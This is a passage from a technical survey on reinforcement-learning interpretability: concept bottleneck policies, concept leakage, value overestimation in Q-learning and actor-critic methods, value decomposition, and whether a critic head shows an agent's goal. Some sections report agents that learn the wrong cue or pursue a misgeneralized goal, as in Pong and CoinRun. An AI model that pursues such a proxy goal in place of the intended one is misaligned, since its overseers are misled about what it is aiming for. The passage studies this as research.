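Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained teams of agents in simple video games and gave each agent a concept bottleneck policy. The loss has the same form as joint training in classifiers:

L = L_RL + λ L_C.

L_RL is the standard reinforcement-learning loss, here from PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. L_C adds up one error per concept, such as a squared error for a position or a log loss for a yes-or-no fact.

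Grupen deliberately made concept error a separate loss instead of including concept accuracy in the reward. Agents rewarded for accurate concept scores could have increased their reward by avoiding states in which the concepts are hard to predict. The separate loss changes the parameters that produce the scores without giving agents that incentive.

Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values between 0.01 and 10 for λ, the weight on the concept loss. Policies with λ up to 0.5 earned as much reward as the same network trained without a concept loss. Reward fell when λ was above 0.75. At 5 and higher, it collapsed to zero in every environment except the easiest, because the gradient from the concept loss overwhelmed the gradient from the reward. This is a worse failure than in classifiers, where a large λ lowers accuracy somewhat.

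Grupen also concludes from the matching rewards that the chosen concepts were sufficient for the tasks, which doesn't quite follow because leakage could make up for missing concepts. Better evidence comes from a variant with a stop-gradient between the concept layer and the action part, which kept reward from altering the scores. In the one environment where Grupen compared the two, this variant earned about as much reward as the joint version.

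### Overwriting what an agent records about its teammate

The main intervention experiments used a cooking game in which two agents fetch tomatoes, cook them and deliver soup. Grupen ran ten policies trained with λ = 0.1 for 100 episodes on each of five random seeds, replacing all of an agent's scores about its teammate with a fixed value. In a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, some pairs lost most of their reward and others lost none. Recordings showed that an affected pair had divided the work, while an unaffected pair had cooked separately. In a kitchen with a divider, where the agents have to pass items across, reward fell to near zero for all policies.

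When Grupen overwrote the scores one at a time with a fixed value, only overwriting the teammate's orientation affected reward. This may have happened only because the fixed value was an unfamiliar input. Grupen therefore replaced the orientation scores with the network's average output for the teammate's most common orientation, and then with the same numbers rearranged to indicate other directions. Reward dropped in every case. Agents retrained without an orientation concept came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup.

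This is good evidence that the policies act on the number in the orientation slot, but weaker evidence that the number encodes only orientation. If training for reward had put other information about the teammate into that slot, overwriting the slot would have done the same damage.

Interventions on a policy are also harder to interpret because their effects spread through the environment. When Grupen overwrote two agents' scores in Clean Up, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the agents' rewards moved together, which suggested that they were coordinating. A closer analysis showed that the first agent was timing its moves by a third agent, which cleaned the river. Without accurate information about the cleaner, the first agent collided with the second.

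### When the policy outgrows its concept labels

As a policy improves, it reaches states that an untrained policy never reached, and g may have had no labels for them. The policy itself causes this distribution shift, a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it later receives. Joint training avoids the problem if someone can label every state the agent visits, but that can take millions of labels.

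*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) divides a small labelling budget into rounds. Each round runs the current policy to collect unlabelled states and keeps only a random fraction of them to avoid near-duplicates. Annotators label the states on which five separately trained concept models disagree most. The labels train g, which is then frozen while PPO trains f to produce the policy for the next round.

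The table compares this method with a version that uses its budget in a single round and with joint training on unlimited labels. Each cell gives the share of the maximum reward, then the concept error. The error is the mean squared error in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and the share of wrong predictions in the other environments.

| Environment | One round | Several rounds | Joint, unlimited labels |
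|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 53%, 0.08 | 100%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.01 |
| DoorKey | 99%, 0.09 | 99%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.00 |
| DynamicObstacles | 100%, 0.00 | 99%, 0.00 | 97%, 0.00 |
| Boxing | 98%, 0.14 | 100%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.00 |

Distribution shift did the most harm in CartPole, where labels from the first round poorly represented the states a skilled policy visits. In DynamicObstacles, a three-by-three grid with simple concepts, one round was enough. The full method used between 300 and 3,000 labels in these environments, compared with 1 to 15 million for joint training.

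High reward did not guarantee accurate concepts. In Pong, a simpler method that labelled only the first 5,000 states the agent met reached 98% of the maximum reward with a concept error of 0.54. Some of that error comes from strict scoring, because the Pong concepts have between 88 and 704 possible values and a near miss counts as wrong. But f also learns from g's outputs rather than from the true concepts, so it can adapt to errors that g makes consistently, which a person reading those outputs has not been trained to do.

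The scores can also reproduce an annotator's mistakes. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, supplied the labels for DoorKey, 30% of them were wrong. The trained concept scores were wrong 31% of the time, but the policy still earned 83% of the maximum reward.

Ye and colleagues tested interventions by adding random noise to the concept scores, which lowered reward, and then restoring the true values one concept at a time, which raised it again. This confirms that f responds properly to true values. The test doesn't compare those values with g's undisturbed scores, a comparison that could reveal leakage.

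### Fixed formulas and frozen encoders

Reward cannot distort a concept that a fixed formula computes. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues used this principle to build agents called SCoBots, described in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). An object extractor, trained beforehand, lists the objects on the screen with their positions and sizes. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. Only the last part, which picks an action from the relations, learns from reward. The designers then convert that part into a decision tree. The main experiments assumed a working extractor and took the object data from the game. On nine Atari games, the agents scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks.

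The design exposed a fault in how agents play Pong that high scores had hidden. The game's built-in opponent constantly follows the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball, and agents can learn to follow the paddle instead. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, an ordinary deep agent failed even to catch the ball, although maps of the image regions that influenced it had looked sensible. In a SCoBot, the decision tree shows which distances determine the move. Removing the opponent's paddle from the distance relation corrected the problem by forcing the agent to use the ball.

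The concepts in this case were faithful in both senses, because the value for the paddle's position was accurate and the agent acted on it. The fault was in the agent's choice of cue, and the readable variables were useful because they correctly showed which cue it used.

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) trains agents to play Go on a seven-by-seven board, then extracts concepts from them. It freezes each agent's encoder (the part that turns the board into a list of features) and sorts the features from many positions into 64 clusters, which serve as the concepts. A new policy then learns to play from the cluster number alone. The new policy can't change the concepts, but in the agents trained by reinforcement learning, reward had already shaped the encoder.

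Overwriting the cluster number with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. The new policy's only other input is the rules on legal moves, so some effect was close to guaranteed, and the figure mainly shows how often two clusters lead to different moves. In a more informative test, replacing the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever cluster 16 was active, which was 15.4% of the time, cut its win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same for the most common cluster, which was active 33% of the time, cut the win rate only to 90.6%.

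These clusters have no labels, so their accuracy can't be judged until somebody gives them a meaning. They may also carry very little information. One encoder, trained to imitate an expert program, put every position that came up during play into the same cluster, and its policy still won 98% of its games by always taking the same action. On the Atari game Breakout, the same procedure produced a policy that did no better than random play.

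### How many concepts, and how accurate

All of these designs except PRISM need someone to choose the concepts. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice. Their principle is that two states with the same concept values should also have similar action values, because the policy cannot tell them apart. They define the error of a set of concepts as the worst violation of this rule,

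ε = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

taken over all actions and all pairs of states with identical concept values, where Q belongs to the best unrestricted policy. The best policy that sees only the concepts then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value.

Their small example has four states in a ring, with a reward of 1 for each step spent in state 1 or 3. With γ = 0.9, an agent that sees only whether the state is even can stay put in odd states and move in even ones, for an average value of 9.5. An agent that sees only whether the state is divisible by 3 confuses state 1, where it should stay, with states 2 and 4, where it should move, and averages 9.1. The general bound is loose, allowing a loss of 20,000 times ε when γ = 0.99.

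In MiniGrid, a grid world with a key and a door, more accurate concept predictors made training faster, while more concepts raised the reward the policy could eventually reach. These effects were harder to separate in CartPole. On a scale from 0 to 100, reward there never exceeded 38 with two concepts or 43 with 85% accuracy, but reached 77 with three concepts at 95%. In Pong and in a simulation of insulin dosing, even 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal reward. Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. Raman and colleagues prove that errors on a single state can be enough to merge the two states that most need to be kept apart.

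They also corrected a random half of the concept scores while deliberately undertrained agents were playing. Agents with concepts chosen by their method then earned more reward than agents with any other selection, by 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. These figures compare selections after correction, but the chosen concepts were already ahead before it. In CartPole, the gain from correction itself was smaller, at 7% with half the scores corrected and 30% with three quarters corrected.

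### Leakage after reward training

To test whether training for reward had leaked extra information into the concept scores, Grupen replaced all of the agents' scores with the true values at every step of 100 Clean Up episodes, again with five seeds. Policies that relied heavily on leaked information should have lost much of their reward, but reward dropped only very slightly. Grupen concludes that some leakage may exist, but that the scores mostly encode the true concepts.

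The result is encouraging, though the test can understate leakage. Replacing the scores also corrects their errors, which should raise reward and may offset part of the reward lost by removing leaked information. Gains and losses cancel in a similar way in the CTL measure for classifiers. The test also detects only information that the policy uses. It covers one game, in which labels were available at every step.

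Ye et al. and Raman et al. measured concept accuracy but not leakage. The near-zero errors for joint training in the table are therefore compatible with a good deal of leakage, as they were in classifiers. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) reports 91.9% concept accuracy for a robot-arm system whose concepts are part of its learned model of the environment. That figure comes from recorded data, before the robot began learning from reward through its own actions. Balloch later compared the concepts' internal representations before and after a change of task and found that training on concept labels kept them more stable, although a stable representation can still be inaccurate or leaky.

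Ye and colleagues freeze g, so information can leak just as it can when a classifier is trained sequentially. For concepts with a fixed set of values, they pass on only the most likely value, which removes most of the potential for leakage. Raman and colleagues also train g first, but they pass on its raw outputs to preserve information, which allows the same kind of leakage that let a classifier predict parity from "is a 4" and "is a 5".

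One of their results may be a sign of leakage. In Pong, their selection method did poorly compared with the alternatives when the policy received true concept values, but matched the best of them when it received g's raw outputs. They suggest that the selected concepts make better use of uncertainty, but extra information in the raw outputs could produce the same pattern. Replacing those outputs with true values in the trained policy, as Grupen did in Clean Up, would help show how much the policy depends on the raw outputs.

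## Value estimates inflated by the policy that maximises them

Many agents estimate Q(s, a), the expected future reward from taking action a in state s, and choose the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent therefore uses its estimates, but keeping them accurate is harder, because choosing the highest estimate favours actions whose values are overestimated.

### How a maximum selects for errors

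Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, learns these values from experience. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the update moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. The agent doesn't have to wait for the end of an episode to learn, but errors in the later estimates enter the earlier ones.

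Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus an error ε that averages zero. Then

E[max (Q + ε)] ≥ max Q.

This happens because the highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for the truly best action, and that estimate is right on average. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect as a main cause of researchers' failures when combining Q-learning with neural networks.

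If four actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is below x only when all four estimates are. This has probability ((1 + x)/2)⁴, so the highest estimate averages (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. For n actions and errors of up to ε in either direction, Thrun and Schwartz give the average as c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Bootstrapping then compounds the error. Suppose that every reward is 0 and that fresh errors of the same kind arise at each step. If the estimates for the next state are already too high by b on average, the new target is too high by γ(b + 0.6). With γ = 0.99, the bias is 0.594 after one step, 1.18 after two and about 38 after a hundred. It settles where b = 0.99(b + 0.6), which gives

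b = 0.99 × 0.6 / 0.01 = 59.4.

The true value of every action is still 0. Thrun and Schwartz used the same recursion for a path of finite length leading to a goal, and the recursion approaches 59.4 as the path gets longer.

The figure depends on strong assumptions: the errors are independent, uniform, zero-mean and drawn afresh at every step, and all actions are equally good. The bias disappears if one action is so much better than the others that the errors can't make another look best. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected less bias in board games, where few moves are good, than in navigation, where several movements often lead to equally good places.

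Overestimation does not require the errors to be independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C. The highest estimate must be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors. With four actions and the same error size as in the example, that is 1/3. They also fitted curves to exact samples of the true values. The highest estimate was still too high in almost every state, because the curves were wrong between the samples.

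Inflated values can also reverse an agent's preferences. Values should rise as the agent approaches a goal worth 1. Discounting lowers the estimate with each step away from the goal, while bias raises it. If γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), the bias outweighs the discounting, and the estimates rise with distance from the goal. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, this happens above γ = 0.9375. Thrun and Schwartz tested the prediction on a simulated robot with five actions, and their best method failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the weaker methods often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

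### Separating the choice from the valuation

Hado van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning as a remedy in 2010. It keeps two estimates of each action's value, using one to choose the best next action and the other to evaluate that action. In the four-action example, the second estimate's errors are independent of the choice, so the bias falls from 0.6 to 0.

By 2015, a deep network called DQN had learned to play many Atari games from the screen with ordinary Q-learning. It computed its targets with a copy of itself, called the target network, which it updated only occasionally to keep the targets stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy as the second estimate. In their method, Double DQN, the current network chooses the next action and the older copy estimates that action's value.

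*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* measured the bias by comparing the networks' estimates with the discounted rewards that the finished policies collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games tested. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, its scores fell just as its estimates began to climb steeply. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the rewards collected, and its scores were higher overall. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, its median score was 114.7%, compared with 93.5% for DQN, and its mean was 330.3%, compared with 241.1%. In *Centipede*, however, it scored 21%, compared with DQN's 63%.

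Overestimation does not always harm the policy. DQN played *Pong* optimally with slightly inflated values, and van Hasselt and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every value leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. An agent can play perfectly with every estimate 50 points too high, but those estimates would mislead anyone who read them as forecasts. High game scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent's value estimates are accurate.

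### Policies that climb a critic

A robot arm's joint forces vary continuously, so its controller can't compare every possible action. Actor-critic methods such as DDPG instead train the actor by moving its chosen action in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. Pfau and Vinyals (2016) distinguish this use of critics from their use as baselines in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*.

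When the actor maximises the critic, gradual improvement produces the same upward bias as an explicit maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) prove this in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* by comparing two small updates to the same policy, one that follows the critic and one that follows the true values. Following the critic gives the policy with the higher estimated value, while following the true values gives the policy with the higher true value. So if the critic's estimate for the second policy is not too low on average, its estimate for the first, which the agent adopts, must be too high. The bias from one update may be tiny, but it can build up because the next critic learns from the new policy's inflated values.

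Fujimoto and colleagues found clear overestimation when DDPG learned two simulated walking tasks. The Double DQN remedy barely helped, because the policy changes so slowly that the current network and its older copy give nearly the same estimates. Training two separate critics worked better but left some bias. Their own method, TD3, trains two critics and puts the lower of the two estimates in the target:

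r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, and adds a little noise to a′ so that the actor cannot exploit a narrow peak in the estimates. The table shows average returns on four simulated robots when only the target calculation changes.

| Task | Single critic | Double DQN version | Double Q-learning version | Minimum of two (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
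| HalfCheetah | 9,793 | 10,307 | 9,434 | 9,533 |
| Hopper | 1,837 | 2,156 | 1,774 | 3,305 |
| Walker2d | 2,579 | 3,117 | 3,101 | 4,565 |
| Ant | 850 | 1,092 | 2,446 | 4,185 |

The minimum made an enormous difference on Ant and none on HalfCheetah, so the harm from overestimation depends heavily on the task.

Taking the minimum introduces a downward bias. Suppose that, in the four-action example, the first critic chooses the action and the target uses the lower of two independent estimates. The second critic's estimate is already right on average, and the minimum can never exceed it. The average error is −0.07, which accumulates to −6.6 with γ = 0.99. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this risk because, they argue, an agent seeks out overrated actions and so spreads their inflated values, but avoids underrated ones.

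### Bias that remains after the repairs

Ten years after Double DQN was introduced, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except *Montezuma's Revenge*. They attribute this to the older copy of the network being too similar to the current one to give an independent estimate. They trained two output heads on shared layers, with each head estimating the value of the actions the other chose. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved scores in 47.

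Making the two estimates more independent reduced overestimation further but did not improve play. With two fully separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the overall score improved on Double DQN's by 23%, compared with 31% for the shared version. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and made play substantially worse. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that lower overestimation does not necessarily mean better play, because every change that separates the estimates also affects how well the networks learn.

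*CARE-VI* (2026) reports a similar result from a much simpler experiment. When the agent used one estimate both to choose an action and to value it, a lasting positive bias built up. Taking the value from a separate estimate kept the bias near zero, but the agent still chose actions about as badly as it did with one estimate.

For methods that use a minimum, *Hybrid TD3* (2026) gives a formula for the remaining bias. If two critics have independent, normally distributed errors with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the lower estimate is wrong on average by

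μ − σ/√π.

The two terms cancel only if the critics are too high by about 0.56σ on average. If they are right on average, the minimum makes the target too low. Real critics learn from the same experience, so their errors are correlated and the correction is smaller than the formula suggests. Whether an agent's values end up too high or too low therefore depends on the bias, spread and correlation of the critics' errors, which nobody sets directly. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) lists three later algorithms designed to correct TD3's underestimation.

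Low estimates can also stop an agent from exploring. Suppose one action is worth 5, with an uncertainty of 0.5 in its estimate, and a less familiar action is worth 6, with an uncertainty of 2. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 4.5 and 4, so the agent picks the worse action and never gathers the data that would correct the mistake. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of reversal as the danger of too much pessimism, but finds that moderate pessimism offsets overestimation.

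Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, suspected the same problem in soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that also takes the minimum of two critics. They shrank the actor, in some runs to 1% of its normal number of weights, and left the critics unchanged. Returns fell, the actions became less varied, and the critics' values dropped. A full-size actor also did worse when trained on data collected by a small one, which suggests that poor exploration was part of the cause. Using the mean or maximum of the two critics instead of the minimum raised the values and often restored much of the lost return.

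This is good evidence that the minimum can be too pessimistic for learning, but weaker evidence about whether the values were accurate. Mastikhina and colleagues compared them with a full-size agent's values, not with the rewards the small agents went on to collect. A weaker policy earns less, so some of the drop may have been correct.

Overestimation also persists. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared critics' value estimates with actual returns on real robots, in successful episodes where a person had stepped in to help. On the stretches of poor behaviour it detected, an existing method's values were too high in all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114. Maximisation is probably only part of the cause, because the final reward also raises the values of the robot's earlier mistakes, even though the success may be due to the person's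 help.

Researchers can also change the critic's network to keep its value estimates under control. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) tested layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, on SAC agents that learned Walker2d with frequent updates. A warning rule for runaway values flagged 17 of 32 ordinary runs and none of the 32 normalised ones. But in pairs where neither run was flagged, the normalised agents finished with about a third of the ordinary agents' return.

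### One value head for each part of the reward

A developer can learn little from even an accurate total about why an agent prefers one action. The reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, for example, combines a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and smaller terms for position, speed and angle. A value of 40 could mean a safe landing that uses a lot of fuel or a risky one that uses little.

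Value decomposition gives each part of the reward its own head. In 2022, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied it to SAC and called the result SAC-D. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, the value is the same weighted sum of component values, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

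Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a).

Each head learns from its own part of the reward, and the actor learns to maximise the sum of the heads' outputs. The heads therefore affect the policy's training, which explanations added afterwards could not do.

Taking the minimum of two critics separately for each component can give a total lower than either critic's. Suppose one critic predicts 60 for landing and −20 for crashing, a total of 40, and the other predicts 50 and −5, a total of 45. Taking the lower figure for each component gives 50 − 20 = 30. SAC-D instead takes both figures from the critic with the lower total, which gives 40. This change reduced underestimation. Together with a technique for handling conflicts between the heads' gradients, it brought performance over eight tasks slightly above that of ordinary SAC.

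MacGlashan and colleagues measure how much a component affects a decision by calculating how far the actor's next update would change if that component were removed. A component with a large value can have almost no influence if its value is nearly the same for every action. When a two-legged robot was trained to cross obstacles, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, while the robot was learning to stand still. When the researchers cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually restored it to 1, the robot made more progress early on.

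The heads also exposed errors that a total would have hidden. After the spacecraft touched down, the landing head's prediction stayed flat while the true value rose, because the simulator gave the bonus many steps later and the agent's observations did not change until then. Adding a timer to the observations made the prediction much more accurate. The crash head sometimes predicted a positive value, although the crash reward is never positive. Forcing the correct sign made the head easier to interpret but did not change how well the agent learned, so the agent could learn a good policy even when the head was obviously wrong.

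Splitting the value does not remove maximisation bias, because the actor still favours actions whose total value is overestimated. If the heads' errors are independent and normally distributed, each head's expected share of the inflation is proportional to the variance of its errors, so the noisiest head would be the most inflated. For a head that predicts a penalty, inflation means underestimating the danger, which could matter for rare events such as crashes. MacGlashan and colleagues did not test for this.

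Each head predicts what will happen under the one policy the agent has learned, which maximises the sum of the heads. Suppose a delivery robot will later reach a fork. The left road earns 10 for speed and −4 for damage, and the right road earns 8 and −1. The robot will go right, for a total of 7 rather than 6, so before the fork its heads should read 8 and −1. They do not show how fast the robot could go, or how careful it would be if it were trained only to avoid damage.

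If each head assumed the best choice for its own component, they would output 10 and −1. These sum to 9, but neither road has that total value. MacGlashan and colleagues note that an earlier method with heads of this kind does not reach the best overall policy.

The heads also poorly predict the effects of changing the reward. If a developer doubles the weight on speed, the existing heads correctly give the current policy a new total of 2 × 8 − 1 = 15. But after retraining, the robot would go left for a total of 16, and the damage would rise from 1 to 4. The old damage head was accurate about the old robot, but a developer who used it to predict the retrained robot's damage would underestimate it by three quarters.

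## Value heads used as a training baseline: CoinRun, Pong and language models

When a policy is trained to maximise a critic's estimates, they tend to become too high. PPO, which trained Grupen's teams of agents, puts less pressure on its critic because it mainly subtracts the critic's estimates from the rewards the policy obtained. Such a critic might therefore seem a good place to look for an agent's goals.

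*Human preferences as RL critic values*, an essay from early 2023, proposes that a critic head could give people a simple place to read and edit what an AI system values. For example, developers could prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic. This would be far easier than interpreting the rest of the network. The essay concedes that this method would not settle what people really want or stop the system's values from shifting later.

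In PPO, the critic has no part in choosing actions, and its influence on the policy during training is limited. This conflicts with the proposal's assumption that the critic governs what the system does.

### Why a wrong baseline can still train a good policy

PPO alternates between acting and learning. The current policy collects a batch of episodes, and for each action the algorithm estimates the advantage,

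A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Training then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by more than a set ratio, often 20%. The critic learns separately, from the squared error between its estimates and the rewards that followed.

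Without the limit on changes, this is the plain policy gradient. Each update is the average of ∇log π(a|s) × (Q(s, a) − b(s)), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and b(s) is the baseline. In any state, the baseline's total contribution is

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s)

= b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The first line holds because ∇log π equals ∇π/π, and the second because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. Both steps hold even if b(s) is inaccurate, as long as it doesn't depend on the action.

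Suppose a policy chooses actions A and B equally often, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. The policy has a single parameter, for which ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a positive update makes A more likely.

| Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (accurate) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

Every sample gives the same helpful update when the baseline is accurate, but with a baseline of 10, half of the samples give large updates in the wrong direction. The policy then needs many more samples to learn the same thing.

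### How bootstrapping weakens the guarantee

The proof assumes that the rewards in the update are real. PPO usually replaces some of them with the critic's own estimates, through a formula called generalized advantage estimation:

Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

If λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(s₀). If λ is lower, the estimated values of later states replace part of the observed return. This usually reduces noise, but the later states depend on the action, so errors in their estimated values no longer cancel.

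Suppose A now leads to a state worth 0.6 and B to a state worth 0.4, but the critic estimates these values as 0.3 and 0.5. With λ = 0, no immediate reward and no discounting, the average update is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.05, when it should be +0.05. The policy learns to choose B, and collecting more data won't correct the mistake.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured this effect on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. They estimated the true policy gradient from about two million episodes and compared it with the average updates that different methods would make. From update 500 onwards, the average updates from every version of PPO that bootstrapped pointed further from the true gradient than those from a method with no critic. For the versions that relied most on the critic, the gap grew as training went on.

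The effect of the proposed edits to an agent's values depends on λ. If someone raises the critic's estimate for a state and λ = 1, the advantages of all actions in that state fall by the same amount, and the average direction of the plain policy gradient doesn't change. With a lower λ, the edit makes actions that lead to the state look better, so the policy may learn to reach it more often. The edit therefore changes the policy in the same way that the critic's errors distort it. It also works only if training continues, and the critic's loss will then pull the estimate back towards the observed rewards.

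### CoinRun: a policy that walks past its critic's favourite place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) compared a PPO agent's behaviour directly with its critic. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

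The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent unable to see coins would have. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared the values it assigned to 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the value highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

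So far, the actor seems to head for the end of the level, and the critic seems to value it most. To test whether the agent had learned to go to the wall or just to go right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. But in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. If it had been pursuing what its critic valued most, it should have stopped just before the wall or come back.

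The critic's output was therefore unfaithful in both senses on these levels. It did not track the coin, the only source of reward, and the policy did not act on the critic's output. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the value head would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall and predicted the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between policy and critic could make an agent pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

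A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* raised a similar objection. A person's reward system would respond strongly to heroin, but most people don't want to take it, and the commenter argues that this aversion is in the actor, not the critic. The essay replies that the critic still controls behaviour, apart from errors of generalisation, because it trained the actor. CoinRun suggests that those errors can be large. The reply is stronger for systems that plan, because a program that searches through possible moves uses its value network to judge the results at every decision.

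The wall test is limited because no training episode continued past the coin, so both the critic's values and the policy's actions beyond the wall were extrapolations. The two can also diverge easily in CoinRun, since moving right is nearly always a good idea and a policy can succeed without representing where the level ends. The paper found misplaced goals in other games too, such as mazes, but it compared the policy with the critic only in CoinRun. The experiment shows that a value head can be a poor guide to a competent agent's goal, but one game is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

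An agent can also play better while its value estimates remain inaccurate. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested PPG, a close relative of PPO, on 16 games including CoinRun. On new levels, PPG scored 160% of PPO's score. Two methods of restraining the value network raised this to 168% and 170%, although the value estimates were still biased at the end of training.

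### What separate actors and critics encode

The policy might still contain its own estimate of value. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for one in PPO agents that played Pong against each other. They mostly studied an agent with separate policy and value networks.

The researchers trained one probe without labels. In a two-player zero-sum game, a position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. They recorded each position from both players' viewpoints and trained the probe to find a direction in the activations that gave the two viewpoints opposite values. An extra term in the loss ruled out the trivial answer of 0 for both players. They also trained ordinary probes, using the value head's outputs as labels.

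The probe without labels had some success recovering the value in the late layers of the value network. In the policy network, only the probe with labels could recover it. The probe without labels instead found which side the ball was on or approaching. These features also reverse when the viewpoint changes, so they pass the symmetry test even though they are not values.

This is weak evidence about whether the policy uses a value estimate. The critic gave roughly even values until the ball had passed the agent, so the labels were poor. Dumas and colleagues also did not measure how closely any probe matched the actual returns. A probe trained on these labels may also have reconstructed the value from the ball's position, which any good Pong policy has to represent.

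Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) provide much broader evidence in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on the 16-game collection that includes CoinRun, first with the actor and critic sharing one set of layers, then with separate layers for each. They measured the mutual information between the learned features and several facts about the game. The table gives the change in mutual information for PPO when the layers were separate.

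| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Which moments follow each other | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent needs to know only whether the current part is defective, but to predict its future reward it needs to know how many parts are left. If the agent always makes the right choice, a good part and a defective one earn the same reward, so a perfectly accurate critic could treat them as the same state. Its features would then not show whether the agent should accept the part.

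The actor's features also held more information about future reward, even though they weren't trained to predict it. With a separate critic, the actor extracted almost the same share of the available value information, but the policy visited states that contained more of it. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic biases the policy towards collecting data that help the critic learn. Some additions to the critic's training improved its predictions but made the policy worse.

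That is consistent with the proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because these agents used generalized advantage estimation, which lets the critic's errors affect the policy when λ is below 1. The proof also covers only a single average update, and over a whole training run, differences in noise can lead two policies to different states.

### Language-model critics that know the problem but not the step

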